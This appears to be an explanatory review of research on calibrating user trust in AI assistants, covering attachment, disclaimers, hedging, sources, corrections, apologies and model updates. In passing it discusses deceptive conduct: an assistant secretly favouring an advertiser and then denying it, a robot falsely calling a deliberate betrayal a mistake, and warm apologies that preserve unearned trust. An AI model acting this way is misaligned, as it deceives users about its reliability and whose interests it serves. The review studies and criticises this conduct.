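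In the first session, participants found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and grown used to the cold ones. Over the same month, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warm models. For 23% of participants, attachment grew while liking declined.

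The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than these figures suggest. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week. Participants answered the same question about the end of that week's conversations in every survey, but in the last one they were also losing the model for good, so they may have been sadder without having grown more attached. The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did so reported much more sadness than the rest (66 compared with 36), but people with warm models weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

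Participants' feeling of being understood by the model also fell by 1.7 points a week over the month. They came to see it as a friend or a tool within the first week, and that view hardly changed afterwards. This differs from the staged models of trust, in which identification grows out of knowing the other party well.

None of these questions measures identification directly. People can feel understood without believing that the other party is on their side, since even a con artist can understand his victims well. Friends can also have quite different goals. And a person can be sad to lose a nightly conversation, as she might be when a television series ends, without thinking that the other party has any aims.

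The three attitudes could also lead users to respond to errors differently. A user who merely likes an assistant has no reason to misjudge its accuracy, and can enjoy its company while checking its facts. An attached user has a motive to excuse errors, because admitting that the assistant is unreliable might mean giving it up. A user who identifies with the assistant may sincerely see an error as an honest mistake by something trying to help her, and she would lose the most if she discovered that it was serving somebody else.

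Luchies and colleagues' results suggest that the last of these, the belief that the assistant acts in the user's interests, deserves the most attention. In their studies, people who expected their partner to act in their interests remembered transgressions more kindly, and satisfaction with the relationship didn't account for the effect. If users resemble couples, a user's belief that an assistant acts in her interests should be a better predictor of her leniency toward its errors than how much she likes it or would miss it. The British trial didn't ask participants about this belief, and the Shanghai questionnaire averaged ratings of Tobi's honesty and competence, so neither can show whether the users who held the belief most strongly forgave the most.

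## Which warnings, uncertainty cues and checks keep reliance tied to accuracy?

A user's belief that an assistant is on her side is hard for others to change. It is easier to change what she sees just before she relies on an answer, and companies already add warnings, hedges and links to answers. Ideally, these cues would lead users to follow fewer wrong answers but just as many right ones. If both fall equally, users have become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

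Whether extra caution pays depends on how accurate the assistant is. Suppose it is right with probability p, and a cue lowers the share of right answers that users follow by r points and the share of wrong answers they follow by w points. On yes-or-no questions, the cue makes users more accurate only if

(1 − p) × w > p × r

Many experiments use an assistant that is right half the time, so a cue helps overall if it lowers the rate at which users follow wrong answers by more than it lowers the rate at which they follow right ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the first drop has to be more than 19 times as large as the second. The required ratio is smaller when following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with medicines. Even so, a cue that helps in an experiment could easily make users of an accurate assistant worse off.

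### Standing disclaimers

A warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is meant to prompt users to check answers. But it appears with every answer, so it doesn't help them decide which ones to check. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 warnings accompany a correct answer.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

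This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The estimate was so imprecise that the warning could plausibly have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the warning affected reliance on good and bad advice differently.

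A disclaimer did better in Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The table shows how often people followed advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. (The last two cues come up again below.)

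| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer hinted at but not stated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only cue that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed. But the researchers tested this ratio 12 times, including three ways of scoring the jar task, and one significant result in 12 could easily be chance. In the jar task, the disclaimer made little difference to how well people separated good advice from bad.

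The experiment took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Lee and See describe this in operators, who responded more slowly when false alarms were common.

More specific warnings might last longer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider it more promising to tell users where a system tends to fail, because such warnings improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three tasks. A user who knows that an assistant often invents citations can check the citations and accept the grammar. However, none of the 18 studies compared risky and safe content in the same experiment, so nobody has shown that users would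 check this selectively.

Warnings in chatbots' answers have become rare, at least on health. According to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, researchers put 500 health questions to models from OpenAI, Google and other companies and found that 1% of outputs from 2025 included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

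An assistant can also express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two ways of doing so on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers hedged answers at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong.

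| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Both hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones, probably because they led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But hedging didn't eliminate over-reliance. Participants still agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers than people who never saw its answers, who would have agreed with only 35% of the wrong ones.

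Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, because only those significantly raised a group's overall accuracy (from 64% with no hedges to 73%). But in the table, impersonal hedges had the larger effect on the answers they were attached to. One explanation is that "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the system, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt only that answer. The first-person group agreed with 56% of wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% among people who never saw a hedge. The first-person group was also more likely than the impersonal group to blame the hedges on the AI's limitations (21% compared with 7%). These comparisons were exploratory, so they only suggest this explanation.

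If the first explanation is right, first-person hedges work partly by lowering trust in everything the assistant produces. Participants who saw these hedges were less willing to use the system again, though they rated it about as trustworthy as other participants did.

By the formula above, the first-person hedge in this experiment would make users more accurate only if the assistant was right less than 74% of the time, and the impersonal hedge only if it was right less than 57% of the time. A more accurate assistant has to hedge selectively to help users. Suppose it gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and users react to first-person hedges as these participants did. Hedging half of the answers at random would make users reject about 1.4 more right answers and only 0.2 more wrong ones. Hedging just ten answers, including four of the wrong ones, would make them reject about 0.2 more right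 answers and 0.3 more wrong ones. The gain is small, but users would also learn that hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

Selective hedging requires a good estimate of which answers are wrong, which is different from how sure a model is of its next word. Bo and colleagues highlighted the words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, using the deepest colour for those below about 37%. On the logic questions, people followed bad advice less often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues propose that developers measure how much people rely on a model's answers, as well as whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

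Kim and colleagues showed participants the hedges in a single session of about 20 minutes, and note that people may react differently when they use a system repeatedly.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Links to sources make an answer easier to check, but an explanation can simply make it seem complete. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment comparing the two. In one session, 308 Americans answered eight obscure factual questions with help from prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither.

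| Answer came with | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the assistant gave neither sources nor explanations, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they would help however accurate the assistant was. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers and made people more confident in their final answers.

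Sources alone gave the best protection against wrong answers, but adding an explanation could work better with a more accurate assistant. The explanation increased agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate assistant, the combination would lead to more correct answers overall whenever the assistant was right more than 57% of the time, though users would still accept more of its wrong answers than they would with sources alone.

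Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful, so the difference may not be due to what they read. All the sources were real and most were accurate. If an assistant cites pages that don't support its claims, the links could increase unearned trust among people who never open them.

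Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, so the questions they appeared on may have differed in other ways too. Park and colleagues, who inserted contradictions deliberately, also found that people often notice them. A developer could use software to detect and highlight contradictions, but better models may contradict themselves less often while still being wrong.

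AI explanations may do more harm than good for people who know little about the subject. In a randomised trial reported in *Study* (Solan, 2026), misleading explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones didn't significantly raise it.

Questioning the assistant isn't a reliable check either. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

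Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. Many failed to find the problems they expected, and participants generally rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems. Finding no problems is some evidence that a chatbot is reliable, but only if the user would have recognised one. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to report problems, so a check that depends on users' own judgement may work worst for those most at risk of relying on the chatbot too much.

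### Making users think first

Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to require users to think before they can accept an answer. For example, a user who has to answer the question herself first can compare her answer with the assistant's and will notice when they disagree.

Bo and colleagues point out that answering first was already a form of cognitive forcing in their experiment, even for the group that saw no cue. The same applies to the medical students, who also answered first and rarely changed their diagnoses. But none of these experiments randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the AI's answer immediately, so they can't show how much answering first helps. It probably also has a drawback, because people who defend their first answers will defend them even when they're wrong.

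The third cue in Bo and colleagues' experiment gave people the reasoning but left them to work out the answer. On the logic questions, this reduced over-reliance without significantly reducing how often people followed good advice. On the jars, where they had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved more than halfway towards good advice fell from 80% to 45%, and the share who moved that far towards bad advice fell from 61% to 45%. They had become equally likely to follow either, perhaps because many decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

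All of this happened in one short session, with participants who couldn't skip the first answer. Someone using a chatbot at home can type anything into the box or switch to an assistant that doesn't require a first answer. Required steps may therefore be more practical in hospitals or schools, where someone else decides how the software works.

### Adjusting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, propose that an assistant should use different cues depending on how much the user trusts it. Their participants were graduates answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. Each solved 30 problems in one session. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

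Participants' trust ratings predicted how they handled the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. But the researchers didn't control who trusted the AI, so trust may not have caused these differences. Less confident doctors, for example, may have trusted the AI more and also been worse at spotting its mistakes.

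When someone's trust was below 5, the researchers had the assistant add a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, the assistant added a reason why the answer might be wrong. Each addition worked as intended in separate experiments. A further experiment with 60 people used both, with a real language model, Llama 3.1, as the assistant. At moments of high trust, people accepted 42% of wrong answers, compared with 56% without the extra text. At moments of low trust, they rejected 44% of right answers instead of 65%. Their accuracy at these moments rose from 58% to 68%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more or less cautious.

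A delay alone could help too. When trust was high, making people look at the AI's answer for ten seconds before deciding improved their accuracy. Showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the answer appeared made no difference when trust was low. That may be because the second pause gave people nothing to think about, but it was also meant to address too little trust rather than too much.

An ordinary assistant doesn't know how much its user trusts it, and few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of the session. One method keeps a running score τ between −1 and 1 and updates it after each answer:

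new τ = s × (1 if the answer was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − s) × old τ

Here, s sets how quickly old answers lose influence. With s at 0.2, five right answers in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.67, and one error then lowers it to 0.34. The scores correlated at 0.43 with people's actual ratings. The best of the five methods reached 0.51, and none could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. The estimate should be even worse in everyday use, because usually neither the assistant nor the user learns whether an answer was right.

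High trust is appropriate when the assistant deserves it. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a prototype that estimates both the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, and responds only when the two differ by more than a set amount. It estimates trust mostly from whether the user accepts the system's outputs, so it could easily count people as trusting when they follow advice only because they have no alternative. A human observer had to supply the evidence about trustworthiness. The trial had only 15 sessions and no comparison group, so it shows that such a system can run but not that it improves calibration.

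Adapting an assistant to users' trust may also work worst for the users who trust it most. Srinivasan and Thomason found that counter-arguments were less useful when the assistant always showed them, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. An adaptive assistant would always show counter-arguments to someone whose trust never falls below 9. Nobody has tested whether such a user would still read them after a month.

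### Reminding users that they are talking to a machine

Lawmakers have mostly focused on making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Blanchard and colleagues note that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable. In 2025, two American states passed laws on companion chatbots, which offer company or friendship. New York's law requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours. California's law requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also give a reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours.

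The three-hour rule will rarely affect someone who talks to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day, however attached she becomes. She will see only the notice at the start, which doesn't address accuracy. Like other standing disclaimers, it doesn't help her tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

Labeling an account as AI can increase trust in it. In *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 60 Chinese high school students read replies from automated accounts on social media. Students who saw a simple "AI social bots" label trusted the accounts more than those who saw no label. A more detailed label, which added that a large language model powered the replies, slightly reduced trust. The simple label may have seemed honest, or these students may have expected an AI to be competent. The groups were small, and the students read replies in a single session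 rather than talking to a companion they knew, so attached users might react differently.

People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, so reminding these users that it is a machine gives them no new information. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had signed up to talk to an AI model, and those in Chandra and colleagues' five-week study knew they were using a chatbot, yet many became attached.

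Supporters of reminders could reply that people who know a chatbot is software may stop thinking about that when absorbed in a long conversation, and a notice could remind them just before they act on its advice. Children and people who are losing touch with reality may also be unsure what they are talking to. There is some evidence that framing matters. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing a model as a companion changes which mental abilities people think it has, but the effects on how much they relied on it were less straightforward.

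Reminders could also do harm. A lonely person may feel worse if a notice interrupts a painful conversation to tell her that the chatbot isn't human. If she confides in it because she thinks a machine won't judge her, the reminder might encourage her to disclose more. A trial could test these possibilities by giving attached users either reminders or no reminders for several weeks, then comparing their loneliness and how often they follow planted errors.

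Even if users notice a reminder that an assistant isn't human, the reminder may address a belief that their trust doesn't depend on. Trust based on identification depends on believing that the assistant shares one's aims, and users can believe this while knowing that the assistant is a machine. If an AI companion recommends a product because the companion's maker earns a commission, disclosing the commission helps a user judge the recommendation more than reminding her that the companion isn't human.

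## What should be disclosed after an error or a change of model?

A disclosure after a wrong answer can correct the user's false belief and give her an accurate view of how reliable the assistant is. These goals can conflict. Suppose an assistant tells a user that her train leaves at 9:40, then apologises warmly and gives the right time, 9:10. She will catch her train, but if the apology impressed her, she may trust the assistant's next answer more than she trusted the first, even though the first was wrong.

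### Who should deliver the correction?

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared three ways of correcting a friendly chatbot called Drew. They had 120 people talk to Drew for about 15 minutes. Drew made small talk, described its tastes in food, and stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a web page, or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. Participants rated their belief in the myth before and after the correction, and Drew's trustworthiness and expertise at the end, all on a scale of 1 to 7.

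| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The three corrections were about equally effective at correcting the myth, but Drew's ratings were significantly higher when it corrected itself. Outside the laboratory, a web page would probably also be worse at correcting beliefs, because many people who heard the error would never see the page.

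Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Their design can't show this, because every participant heard a myth and its correction, and nobody rated Drew's credibility beforehand. If people who never learned of the error would have rated Drew's trustworthiness at 6.2, self-correction lowered it by 0.6 points and the other corrections by 1.4. If they would have rated it at 5.2, self-correction raised it by 0.4. Some participants in the self-correction group said their trust hadn't fully recovered, which suggests at least some damage.

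Whether high ratings after a self-correction are good depends on how many errors the assistant leaves uncorrected. Suppose a user sees an assistant correct itself five times in 100 answers. If it catches half of its errors, it probably missed about five more, but if it catches only one in five, it probably missed about 20. She can't tell which from the corrections alone, so she may be wrong to find them reassuring.

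In Drew's case, the correction did not show an ability to catch errors, because the researchers had planned both the myth and its correction. Yet one participant took it as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." This person may have dropped a false belief about spinach but formed a new one about Drew. Someone in the web-page group decided that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant", and a chatbot's friendliness may have the same effect. Another participant, corrected by Dr. Kerry, thought Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". That was harsh, but closer to what the researchers had done than an honest mistake.

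The experiment also has some bearing on whether closeness makes users resist evidence. In the self-correction group, people who reported telling Drew more about themselves changed their belief in the myth more (correlation 0.38). In the other two groups, the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee infer that a user's bond with a chatbot makes corrections more effective, but only corrections from that chatbot.

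This inference is shaky. Participants rated their connection with Drew after the correction, so those whom Drew had persuaded may have felt closer to it as a result. That would also explain why the pattern was absent when somebody else did the persuading. The correlation differed significantly from the one in the expert group, but not from the one in the web-page group, where a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. Still, there is no sign that people who felt close to Drew clung to its original claim about spinach. They could accept that the claim was wrong without concluding that Drew was unreliable.

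### What can a user learn from an apology?

Chatbots apologise readily when users point out mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies in three imagined conversations. In one, a chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who had said she liked solving problems. In another it invented a citation, and in the third it got a reservation time wrong. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm. Whichever apology it made, the chatbot then gave the same correct information.

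People preferred explanatory apologies overall, especially after the reservation error. After the stereotyped career advice, they preferred empathetic apologies, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, was an excuse. They had no clear preference after the invented citation. Rote apologies were the least popular overall, though people who chose them mostly liked their brevity.

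The study measured which apology people preferred, not how much they trusted or relied on the chatbot afterwards, and it did not test a correction without an apology. A popular apology may also be uninformative. In the explanatory apology for the invented citation, the chatbot said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them. A user who understands this should doubt its other citations too. In the empathic apology, the chatbot expressed regret for the frustration and wasted time, which gives the user much less reason to check the rest. Across the three conversations, about 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. If a chatbot does invent citations, this loss of credibility is a reason to give the explanation.

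Explanations are most useful when they name a specific cause and what somebody has done about it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that made a wrong delivery could explain that it had mixed up the room numbers. A longer explanation was that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a staff member had since cleaned the lens. If the longer explanation is true, customers can reasonably expect fewer errors. The robot could instead promise, "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again", but that gives customers no reason to expect fewer errors. A chatbot can produce any of these sentences even if nobody has looked for the cause.

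Apologies, explanations and promises also become less effective with repetition. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research on robots in which these attempts at repair restored less trust as violations accumulated. Trust fell further after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. People should react this way, because a repeated error shows that the promise was unreliable.

### Mistakes and dishonesty

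Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether people should apologise for a violation of trust or deny it. In their first experiment, 200 students played managers and watched a job interview with an accountant. Her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others heard that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

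An apology generally restored more trust than a denial when a job candidate was accused of ignorance, but a denial restored more when she was accused of deliberate falsification. This was true both of how honest students thought she was and of how willing they were to hire her. Neither response seemed to restore trust completely.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes perform badly, so a mistake is fairly weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that honest people don't cheat, so they treat even one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character. Suppose 1 in 10 accountants is incompetent and 1 in 10 is dishonest. If an incompetent accountant is 10 times as likely as a competent one to make a certain mistake, seeing it raises the probability that she is incompetent from 10% to 53%. If a dishonest accountant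 is 100 times as likely as an honest one to falsify a return, seeing that raises the probability that she is dishonest from 10% to 92%. Someone who apologizes admits the act and signals an intention to do better. After a dishonest act, the admission damages trust more than the signal repairs it.

People can react more strongly to dishonesty than to mistakes even without a long relationship. The students had only just seen the accountant on video, so this reaction alone isn't evidence that trust has reached the identification stage.

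In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether the accusation was true. When the accountant was guilty of deliberate falsification, she fared virtually no worse on most measures if she had lied about it than if she had admitted it. A company whose assistant had secretly favoured an advertiser could therefore be tempted to deny it, even if the truth was likely to come out.

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, repeated the comparison between apology and denial using a robot. In a shooting game, the robot promised 82 people that it wouldn't freeze their spaceships, then froze them. It either claimed to have pressed the wrong button or celebrated, and afterwards it either apologised or denied doing it. Trust was 3.54 out of 7 when the robot claimed a mistake and apologised, 2.73 when it claimed a mistake but then denied freezing the spaceships, and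 2.88 when it celebrated and then apologised.

Of the participants whose robot had celebrated and then denied everything, 60% froze its ship at their next opportunity, compared with 14% of those whose robot had claimed a mistake and apologised. Yet the first group's trust ratings didn't differ significantly from any other group's. Denial may therefore make people less cooperative even when a questionnaire detects no harm. In a separate laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that after both kinds of violation, a robot's denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did.

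In the most successful repair in the shooting game, the robot falsely said it had pressed the wrong button. The researchers had programmed it to freeze its opponent. Sebo and colleagues warn that presenting a failure of honesty as a mistake may mislead people about a robot's abilities and intentions.

The reason for forgiving a person's mistake doesn't apply easily to an assistant. An accountant who gets a tax rule wrong may have been tired, and she can look it up and do better next time. An assistant that gets the same rule wrong may well repeat the mistake for thousands of users unless its developer changes something. Users therefore need to know which other answers a mistake could affect. After a failure of honesty, they need to know who benefited, which recommendations it influenced, and whether the arrangement has ended.

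### Error histories and follow-up

A record of an assistant's errors, broken down by task, could help a user judge how far to trust it. Suppose she has checked 60 translations, of which 58 were right, and 10 tax answers, of which 6 were right. Overall, 64 of the 70 answers (91%) were right, but that figure greatly overstates the assistant's 60% accuracy on tax questions. A record of her complaints alone would be little use because it would list six errors without showing how many answers she had checked.

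The record can still mislead. It would make the assistant seem worse than it is if she checked only answers that look suspicious, and better than it is if she found only the obvious errors. Checking a few answers chosen at random would avoid the first problem and, if the checker were competent, most of the second.

Error histories of this kind are a proposal, not an established safeguard, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. For example, people spot more errors when they are warned where a system tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports that people learn where an AI fails more easily when its errors follow a simple pattern and always occur in the same cases. This suggests that a history would help less with an assistant whose errors seem random.

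Following up once an outcome is known has better support, at least in laboratory studies. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues relied less on an adviser that was always wrong when they learned the correct answers. But the researchers already knew the answers, both in that study and in the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason. An ordinary assistant would have to ask the user whether her train left at the stated time or whether the tax office accepted her form.

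Many outcomes are too weak as evidence about the advice to be worth recording. Suppose a job application succeeds 30% of the time after good advice on a CV and 20% of the time after bad advice, and a user thinks the assistant's advice is equally likely to be good or bad. A rejection should raise her estimate of the chance that the advice was bad from 50% to only 53%. By contrast, checking a train time shows whether the assistant's answer was right. Follow-up should focus on answers that somebody can clearly show to be right or wrong.

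The wording of the assistant's question would also matter. A friendly question such as "How did your interview go?" could make a user feel closer to the assistant without helping her judge its accuracy. Asking "Was the interview at the address I gave you?" would add to the record of whether its answers were correct.

### When the model changes

Even an accurate record of a model's performance can mislead users after a company replaces the model. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor using an AI that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. If the developer announced only that accuracy had improved, it would encourage her to trust the AI more on elderly patients, when she should trust it less.

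Bansal and colleagues tested the problem with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

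After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. These players did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80% if the update introduced new kinds of errors, and better if it introduced no new errors.

In an extreme case, a more accurate AI can lower a player's earnings. A player who knows exactly which 20% of objects Marvin gets wrong can accept its advice on the other 80% and earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new Marvin is wrong on only 15% of objects, but all of them are in the 80% where she trusts it. If she keeps accepting its advice on that 80%, she accepts correct advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

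A model update can introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The later models were better overall, but they got right only 40 to 76% of the cases that the earlier ones had got right. Developers can reduce these new errors by penalizing them more heavily during training. In these tests, a moderate extra penalty preserved more of the earlier correct answers with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one could reduce accuracy more.

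The game compared different kinds of update, so it doesn't show how much a notice would have helped. Players also learned the result of every decision, which let them discover the new errors within the remaining rounds. A chatbot user who rarely learns whether an answer was right would take much longer to discover such errors, and so needs a notice more.

Developers commonly publish release notes and test scores with a new model. These can show that the model is better on average, but not whether a particular user's experience with the old one still applies. If an assistant kept an error history, it could rerun on the new model the questions whose answers the user had confirmed. She might learn that the new model still gets 57 of her 58 translations right, but only 3 of her 6 tax answers. She would then know to discard her experience with tax questions, as well as to give her old record less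 weight overall. The idea is untested, and it would work only for questions whose right answers haven't changed.

### Restoring trust or making it accurate

A company benefits when users regain trust after an error, whether or not its assistant has improved. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, reports that recovering trust is both the most popular reason for studying these apologies and the outcome that researchers most often evaluate. By this standard, an apology can succeed even if the assistant keeps making the same mistake. Sen and Lee advise designers to see small talk and self-disclosure partly as "groundwork for future repair and persuasion". If they are right about the effects, small talk and self-disclosure could help users accept corrections, but they could also preserve trust that an error should have reduced.

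The company's interests and the user's often coincide. If one harmless mistake makes a user abandon an assistant that is right 95% of the time, she may lose a useful tool, and the company loses a customer. The company may also want her to be careful with medical answers, because a serious mistake could damage its reputation. Their interests diverge most when she already trusts the assistant too much, because telling her so may make her use it less.

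Researchers could instead judge a repair by how close it brings users' expectations to the assistant's accuracy. Suppose an assistant gets 80% of nutrition questions right. Users who see it correct itself expect it to get 92% right in future, while users who read the correction on a web page expect 75%. The second group trusts the assistant less, but their estimate is off by 5 points rather than 12.

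The assistant could still deliver the correction itself, where users will see it, and include its record on similar questions. After correcting the claim about spinach, it might add that 3 of the 12 nutrition answers the user had checked were wrong. A trial could show this record to half of the users and test whether it brings their expectations closer to the assistant's accuracy, or whether a pleasant apology affects them more. Outside auditors would need access to the underlying data, because a company that chooses which errors to count can make almost any record look reassuring.
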